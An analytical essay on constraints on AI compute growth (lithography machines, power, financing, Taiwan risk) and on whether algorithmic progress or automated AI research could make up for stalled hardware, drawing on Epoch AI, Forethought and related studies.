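| Same plans, counting only machines delivered by the end of 2028 | 151–166 |
| 75% uptime | 172 |
| 25% more exposures per gigawatt | 166 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 635 |
| Half of all exposures go to other products | 103 |

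The 75% uptime is an older ASML average from AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, and it includes time spent on upgrades. The row with more exposures reflects chipmakers' growing use of EUV. By the early 2030s, a new type of memory, 3D DRAM, could instead reduce the number of exposures needed, because it would store many more bits per exposure.

Even errors this large don't change the timing much. Sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year and chips become about 1.4 times as efficient, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. That power is 20–30 gigawatts in 2026 and would reach the 200-gigawatt limit in 2029 or 2030. Doubling the limit would delay reaching it by only 14 months. The limit would restrict the number of chips, but it would not yet be a full production plateau, because the compute produced each year would still grow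 as chips become more efficient.

Even with enough machines, there might still be too few fabs. At Patel's rates, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3-nanometer wafers a year, more than three times the 2025 output of all advanced logic. Patel considers clean rooms the main bottleneck for 2026 and 2027.

Chipmakers could also go back to older fabs, which make 7-nanometer chips and need little or no EUV. Patel doubts this would help much because AI models run on many chips at once and lose speed whenever data moves between them. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips when serving certain models at high speed, far more than the difference in arithmetic speed would suggest. But he also says both use the same generation of process, so the gain came from better design and faster links. Some of those improvements would work on 7-nanometer chips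 too. The older chips would use more energy per operation, but in a severe shortage many buyers would probably accept that.

### Power and grid connections

Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years because developers need permits and have to wait in a queue. Many developers therefore generate power on site, and Patel expects this to supply about half of new capacity by the end of the decade. Large gas turbines are scarce, but developers are also using aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. These cost more, but the difference matters little to developers because an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of electricity would add only ten cents.

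Patel also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity. Utilities build for the hottest days of the year, when demand is 10 to 20% above average. He estimates that the US could free about 200 gigawatts for data centers, a fifth of its grid, if batteries or extra gas plants covered the few hours of peak demand. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

But a chip needs power every year it runs, so demand accumulates. The spare 200 gigawatts would support one year of chip production at the lithography limit, and the next year's chips would need 200 more. If additions grow 1.8-fold a year from 20 gigawatts in 2026, they will total about 450 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Cooling and other losses raise this to between 540 and 580 gigawatts, more than half the capacity of the US grid. Builders can put some of these data centers outside the US, but over 70% of AI data centers are now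 in the country. Patel is probably right that power won't stop growth in the next two years, but his case for 2030 is much weaker.

Construction workers are also scarce. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and building 100 gigawatts at the same ratio would take over 400,000. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to get around it by assembling whole sections of data centers in Asian factories.

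### Why larger projects take longer

A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data center for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion would require chipmakers to build new fabs, which takes four to five years including permits. Epoch AI estimated from these cases that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

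Longer lead times would slow growth because investors prefer to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase took about three years. If the next tenfold increase took four years and the one after that took five, growth would fall to about 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

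So far OpenAI has sped up instead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors and suppliers did not wait for the results of each round. Google, for example, has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Epoch AI had anticipated this objection and the possibility that companies would build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Lead times could still cause trouble later, because companies that order years ahead will find it harder to adjust if revenue falls short.

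### Money

Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so they can't pay for much more growth out of current earnings.

OpenAI has increased its compute about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once the leading developers use most of that supply, they can only grow as fast as the whole industry does. Epoch AI points out that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. Even with performance per dollar improving by 30 to 49% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 to 9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic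 growth.

Reaching the lithography limit would cost a similar amount. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion, so 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion. The EUV machines would be a tiny part of that. ASML sold 17 of them for $4.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, so the machines for one gigawatt a year cost less than $1 billion, and they last for many years. Buyers would be willing to pay ASML to expand if they could afford the rest. Spending would reach $10 trillion in 2031 if it kept growing by 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, but investors may well refuse to fund that growth before lithography becomes the limit.

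Whether companies keep investing in computing hardware depends on revenue. Patel estimates that about $50 billion of equipment supported Anthropic's revenue of $20 billion a year in early 2026. At the same ratio, each trillion dollars of investment would have to bring in another $400 billion of revenue a year. That is a lot, but Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion.

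Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares, so their growth depends on the confidence of lenders and investors. In late 2025, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the data centers it had ordered. OpenAI then raised $110 billion and the doubts faded. They returned in October 2026, when the cost of insuring against defaults by US technology companies reached a record, according to Khaleej Times. A credit crisis could cut orders within months, but the fabs would still exist, so output would probably level off or fall temporarily.

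### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

The compute used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than elevenfold a year. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that high costs, a limited supply of chips and engineering difficulties would soon slow this growth.

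The forecast was right about that trend. Training compute for the largest language models has since grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on the most recent models is sparse. But hardware continued to grow rapidly, and it would have been a serious mistake to take the forecast to mean that this growth was nearly over. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the forecast, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Revenue and investment paid for training runs that would have looked absurdly expensive in early 2022, and TSMC could shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips.

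Forecasts that a single bottleneck would end growth have a similar record. Shortages of packaging, power and memory were real, but buyers paid more, suppliers expanded and engineers found substitutes. This is a good reason to distrust any exact date for the end of growth, including one calculated from the supply of EUV machines.

Past growth is a weaker reason to expect growth to continue for another decade. In 2022 AI spending was small compared with the world economy, and most advanced fabs were making other things, so there was plenty of money and fab capacity to shift to AI. Neither reserve is large any more. A tenfold increase in AI spending from $1 trillion would take nearly a tenth of the world's output, and AI chips already use most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. The industry can overcome a shortage of one component much more easily than simultaneous shortages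 of machines, power and money.

### How Taiwan could cause a supply cut-off

The limits described so far would slow the growth of chip production or hold production level. The loss of Taiwan's output is the clearest way supply could be cut off, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic wafers there and does most of its CoWoS packaging there. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war or blockade could stop exports. A severe earthquake could also damage the fabs.

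If chip supplies from Taiwan were cut off, new deliveries of AI chips would mostly end within two to four months. TSMC makes the logic dies for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Chips that had already left the island would still reach customers. Memory makers in South Korea could continue to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but there would be few processors to attach it to.

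Other companies could replace only a fraction of the lost output. If they make 10% of advanced logic wafers, they produce 320,000 to 350,000 a year. By Patel's ratio, that would be enough for 5 to 6 gigawatts of AI chips if they made nothing else. Designers would first have to adapt their chips to another company's process, which takes a year or more. TSMC's plant in Arizona would add some capacity, but its chips would still need packaging. A conflict with China could also interrupt the supply of circuit boards, many of which come from Chinese factories.

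ASML could replace the necessary machines fairly soon, since producing 20 gigawatts of chips a year takes about 68 EUV machines, roughly what the company makes in 2026. But new fabs would take four to five years, and Samsung and Intel have not matched the skill of TSMC's engineers in running them. If 9% of installed chips failed each year, 62 to 69% of the world's AI compute would still be running when the first new fabs opened.

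## The argument that AI progress depends on more hardware

A shortage of machines, power or money would matter much less if AI could keep improving on the chips that already exist. The argument that it can't has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable as effective compute grows.
2. Physical compute has supplied much of that growth.
3. Algorithmic progress also needs growing compute.
4. No other input can take the place of more hardware.

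If all four premises are true, AI progress will slow sharply when hardware stops growing. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on whether better algorithms need more compute. If they don't, effective compute would still triple every year, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. If they do, progress would lose its two main sources, hardware growth and better algorithms, at once. The last premise would be false if AI systems could do enough research to make up for the missing hardware.

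### Capability and compute

The clearest evidence that compute improves models comes from training the same kind of model at many sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this with small language models. The removable error was proportional to *C*^−0.093, where *C* is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut that error by about 19%. The formula fitted the results almost perfectly.

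Users care about what a model can do, though, and not about its prediction error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single scale of capability. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and assumed that

score = σ(*a*(*k* − *d*)).

Here *k* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

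GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year. Each full unit multiplies a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can complete, by about 40.

Capability rose in a roughly straight line while compute grew exponentially, as would be expected if every doubling of effective compute brought the same improvement. But the trend can't show that compute was the cause, because developers also had more staff, better data and better methods each year.

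Meta's Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison. Meta released eight of them within eight months of 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, so they probably differ mainly in size and compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used them to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. However, OpenAI had almost two years to improve its methods between the two models, which may explain some of the improvement.

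### How much of the growth came from hardware

Gains in hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiply together to increase effective compute, so researchers compare them by their logarithms. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, compute would account for log 4 / (log 4 + log 3), or 56%, of the growth in effective compute.

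The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found a sixfold gain a year with their main method, and 10 or 20 times with two others. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its overall guess for the coming year was 20 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

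| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | Share of growth due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2024 study | 56% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, main method | 44% |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 38% |
| 20× | MIRI, overall guess | 32% |

Across Epoch AI's whole range, compute accounts for 26 to 67% of the growth. So hardware has probably supplied a large part of the growth, but it is unclear whether it supplied more than half.

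The efficiency estimates are weak. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and some train their models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure progress. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could have inflated the study's estimated growth rate up to ninefold, as Epoch AI concedes. A gain of 10 times a year would also mean that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

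Training compute figures give a more direct reason to doubt that bigger training runs drove recent progress. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 2.51 on the capability scale, 0.91 above GPT-4. That gap equals about 20 months of progress at the usual rate, and a threefold increase in training compute can explain only a small part of it.

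### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5 is even harder to reconcile with this argument, because it is better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it improved on GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models usually gained in a year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

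Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's improvement to post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

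Tripling the compute for this kind of post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less. If post-training starts with a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises total training compute by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new methods let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. A model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could then be matched for $22 million.

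OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, while competitors such as Anthropic already had better models for coding.

GPT-5 shows that capability doesn't depend only on the size of the final training run. This is consistent with the claim about effective compute, because better methods can raise effective compute even when physical compute falls. But GPT-5 counts against the claim that physical compute supplied most of the growth, at least if one looks only at final training runs.

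GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total use of hardware still went up. The company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer a question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but required much more compute for inference. With a fixed number of chips, a company that lets its models reason for longer can serve fewer users. Better algorithms offset some of this. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms for running open models have become about three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum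 essay, attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

The savings from post-training were also temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would need as much compute as pre-training after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the run's total compute by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The AI safety group Redwood Research similarly warned in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that progress might slow once reinforcement learning used all the compute developers had.

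### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The strongest evidence that better algorithms need more compute comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They took the 2024 study's finding that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a model to see how much it contributes. They tested changes to activation functions, normalization, optimizers and other components in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each ablation measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error without a given change. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

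The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them by the gain from replacing the older LSTM networks gave a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Published estimates for improvements outside these tests, such as better data, would raise the total to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how LSTMs and Transformers scale. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer, invented in 2017, can process all the pieces of a passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a removable error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

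The gap widens because the error of the two networks falls at different rates. It is proportional to *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the efficiency gap is proportional to

*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39,

where *C* is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gap about 2.4 times as large. A method with this property is called scale-dependent, and a company gets its full benefit only by using more compute.

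Another change whose benefit depended on scale was in the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

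Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or untested changes could account for the difference. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements would have made training 20 times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small improvements. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small improvements mattered much less for language models than one large improvement whose value grew with compute.

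The result also means that measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents new algorithms. If developers kept training the same modern Transformer with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% annually, while its advantage over a simpler Transformer would not grow.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

These experiments used tiny models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the largest LSTM had about 20 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight old GPUs. The 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train the largest LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they made the same change in another way, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

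The share of scale-dependent changes is more stable than the total. The forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* quotes an earlier version of the paper, which had a total of 6,930 and a share of 89%. Scale-dependent changes also remained the majority in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried. But few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, and better settings could improve their results at large sizes.

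A more serious problem is that most of the result comes from a single invention, the Transformer. Everything after the early Transformer contributed only about a tenfold gain (3.7 × 2.6), and most of the later components tested helped about equally at every scale. It is hard to predict from one case whether the next major invention will also depend on scale.

There are some signs that it might. The reconstruction counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which increased with compute.

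Reinforcement learning probably needs scale as well, because a model must sometimes solve a task before training can reinforce what worked. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Small models also stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. But nobody has published a measurement of how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, so its need for scale remains a plausible guess.

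The best evidence against this argument comes from improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using seven published recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Both changes together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The training runs were the same size for every year's data and recipe, so none of this gain depended on larger runs.

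Gundlach and colleagues could easily have missed gains from better training data, because they kept the data fixed and measured how well models predicted it. A model trained on better text may answer questions much better without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

However, larger models may gain less from carefully selected data. They have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and heavy filtering forces developers to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a paper which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Most of the newer collections were also selected from the same scrape of the web, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from it. Patel and Han add that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing numerical errors and memory shortages. Such improvements would be worth little if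 runs stopped growing.

### Why cheap copies don't settle the question

The high estimates from Ho and colleagues and from MIRI seem to show that algorithms improve very quickly without more compute. Aaron Scher of MIRI measured how the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark index fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the results he trusted most was 57-fold a year.

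But Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that reaches a new level of capability, and a year later another company reaches the same level with 10²⁵. The measured gain in efficiency is tenfold. But if the second company trained its model on the first model's answers, it depended on the 10²⁶ FLOP run. The first company cannot use this method to get the capability of a 10²⁷ FLOP model with 10²⁶ FLOP, because there is no such model to copy.

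DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of a language model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is an efficiency gain of more than 30 times. But training DistilBERT required a trained BERT, and DistilBERT was no better than the original.

Competitors can also copy less directly, by learning from a successful large training run that a method works, so they don't have to use compute on the alternatives. If hardware stopped growing, cheap models would probably keep catching up with the best existing ones for a while. They would then run out of better models to learn from unless the leaders found another way to improve.

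Distillation can't explain all of the measured gains. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find fast progress. It adds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, does much better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested that gpt-oss-20b could also have learned from a larger model.

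Scher's estimates are also very noisy, ranging from about 2 to 30,000 times a year for different scores. A critic in the same discussion objected that developers train newer models more for benchmarks and that reasoning models shift compute from training to inference, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

### Progress with a constant amount of compute

Two calculations roughly estimate how fast algorithms improve when compute stays the same. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 1.9 times a year instead of 3.5, and nearly all of it comes from the switch to Transformers. Patel and Han estimate a similar rate of 1.57 times a year. On this evidence, pre-training methods would keep improving without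 more compute, but only about half as fast.

These figures come from runs millions of times smaller than today's largest, and they leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. They also hold only the size of a training run constant, while the researchers who invented the methods had more and more compute for experiments.

Large experiments matter because small ones can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at a small scale but fail at a large one. A method that depends on scale may also look useless in a small test, and researchers who can't run a large one will never find out that it works.

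This shows that algorithmic progress needs a lot of compute, but not that it needs more every year. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of methods worth using, which researchers then take years to explore. If hardware stopped growing, they could still work through the methods that had only recently become practical. In a production plateau, they could even do larger runs for several years, but after a supply cut-off they would have less compute each year.

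## Whether automated research could replace hardware growth

Even with a fixed number of chips, AI systems might speed up algorithmic progress by doing the research themselves. Every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more automated researchers, so a company could expand its research workforce without hiring anyone or buying chips. If these researchers found improvements fast enough, the improvements could make up for the lack of hardware growth, and the last premise of the argument would be false.

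### The feedback loop

Economists describe this loop with a model they first developed for innovation in general. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = *cE*^λ / *A*^β,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. With constant effort, progress slows down. But if AI systems do all the research, doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Put differently, each doubling of all the research done so far has to more than double efficiency.

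Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how fast this could go. They averaged estimates from three fields of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

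The λ in this calculation is suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* would delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months. More seriously, the doubling times in the original calculation add up to only about 19 months, so the formula predicts infinite progress within two years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down in this limit.

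It is also uncertain whether *r* is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges include values below 1. Researchers measured *r* while hardware was growing rapidly, so they may have credited software with gains that needed more compute, especially where algorithms depend on scale. But most estimates leave out post-training, and including it would raise *r*.

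### How far labor can replace compute

The formula also leaves out experiments. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training models. If the stock of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same compute. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. A high σ means labor and compute can easily replace each other.

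Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research output. With equal weights on research compute *K* and labor *L*, it is

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, the formula becomes *F* = √(*KL*). Suppose compute stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, so output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. The table shows the results for other values of σ.

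| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research no matter how much labor there is. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved. If they did, even a constant human staff would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* has to be above 2, higher than any of the central estimates for the three fields.

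### Making up for missing hardware

Automated research could replace hardware growth for a while without ever causing an explosion. If training compute has grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. To match that rate with constant hardware, algorithmic efficiency would have to double about 2.3 times as often as it does now.

An example shows how long automated research could replace hardware growth. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a company suddenly gets 1,000 times as much research labor, which then grows in proportion to efficiency. If σ is 0.5, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.2-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, far below the old twelvefold pace. If σ is 1, it grows about 340-fold in the first year but only 4-fold in the second, so effective compute would stay ahead of the old trend for a little over three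 years and then fall behind. If σ is 2, the formula gives a thousandfold gain in less than two weeks, which can't happen because large training runs take months.

Research labor could plausibly grow a thousandfold if AI systems become as good as human experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Current models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so that would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for errors. Leading companies employ thousands of people. But the same chips now serve paying users, so without new hardware, OpenAI would have to give up much of its revenue to run that many automated researchers.

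### What four companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for training, which gave them 27 observations. They checked how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

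The first specification counts research compute in ordinary units and gives σ = 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. The second divides research compute by training compute to count how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without more experiments.

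The two results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. As the price of compute fell, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is what they would do if it could replace labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The second specification uses that cost, so in it companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they had no good substitute for it.

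Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not bias either result if the true ratio was constant, but it could bias both if the true ratio changed over time.

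The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but the change takes the estimate below 1, where compute eventually limits progress.

### Whether experiments can be made smaller

Much of the case for a software-only acceleration comes from Forethought. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that AI systems able to do all AI research could set one off. Davidson and Houlden then modeled how large and fast it would be. Their model includes the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing benefit of adding parallel researchers, and *r*, for which their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

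Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, suggest several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers could learn to predict the results of large experiments from smaller ones, as they already do with scaling laws. Better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs, and automated researchers could turn to ideas that need little or no testing.

In response to the point that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, Whitfill and Wu argue that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment usually does the same for the largest training run. If the company uses the savings to train a better model, an experiment at the new frontier still takes the same share of its chips as before. A one-time saving from running smaller experiments doesn't change the long-run condition either. A company that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size can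 do a thousand times as many, but that number stops growing unless the company keeps getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

This is a good argument against endless acceleration but a weak one against a large temporary gain. A thousandfold increase in useful experiments would help researchers as much as a thousandfold increase in research compute, and it could make up for years of lost hardware growth. It is unclear whether this is possible, because nobody has shown that AI systems can identify which small runs are misleading.

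Companies could measure σ much more directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, with AI systems supplying the labor to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks that still need people

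Some research tasks may remain beyond AI systems for years. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work a chip can do on automated tasks, from capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

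He estimates that the efficiency of running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first by that of the second gives *r* = 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he derives *r* = 3.45 from the growth of time horizons. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both values of *r* were above 1 in 49% of cases. He does not consider the 49% a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are poor. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result.

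Tadepalli's model doesn't include the compute needed for experiments, and including it would make acceleration less likely. The model also leaves out full automation and counts better-than-human research judgment only as a gain in efficiency, so it could underestimate progress if AI systems became much better researchers than people.

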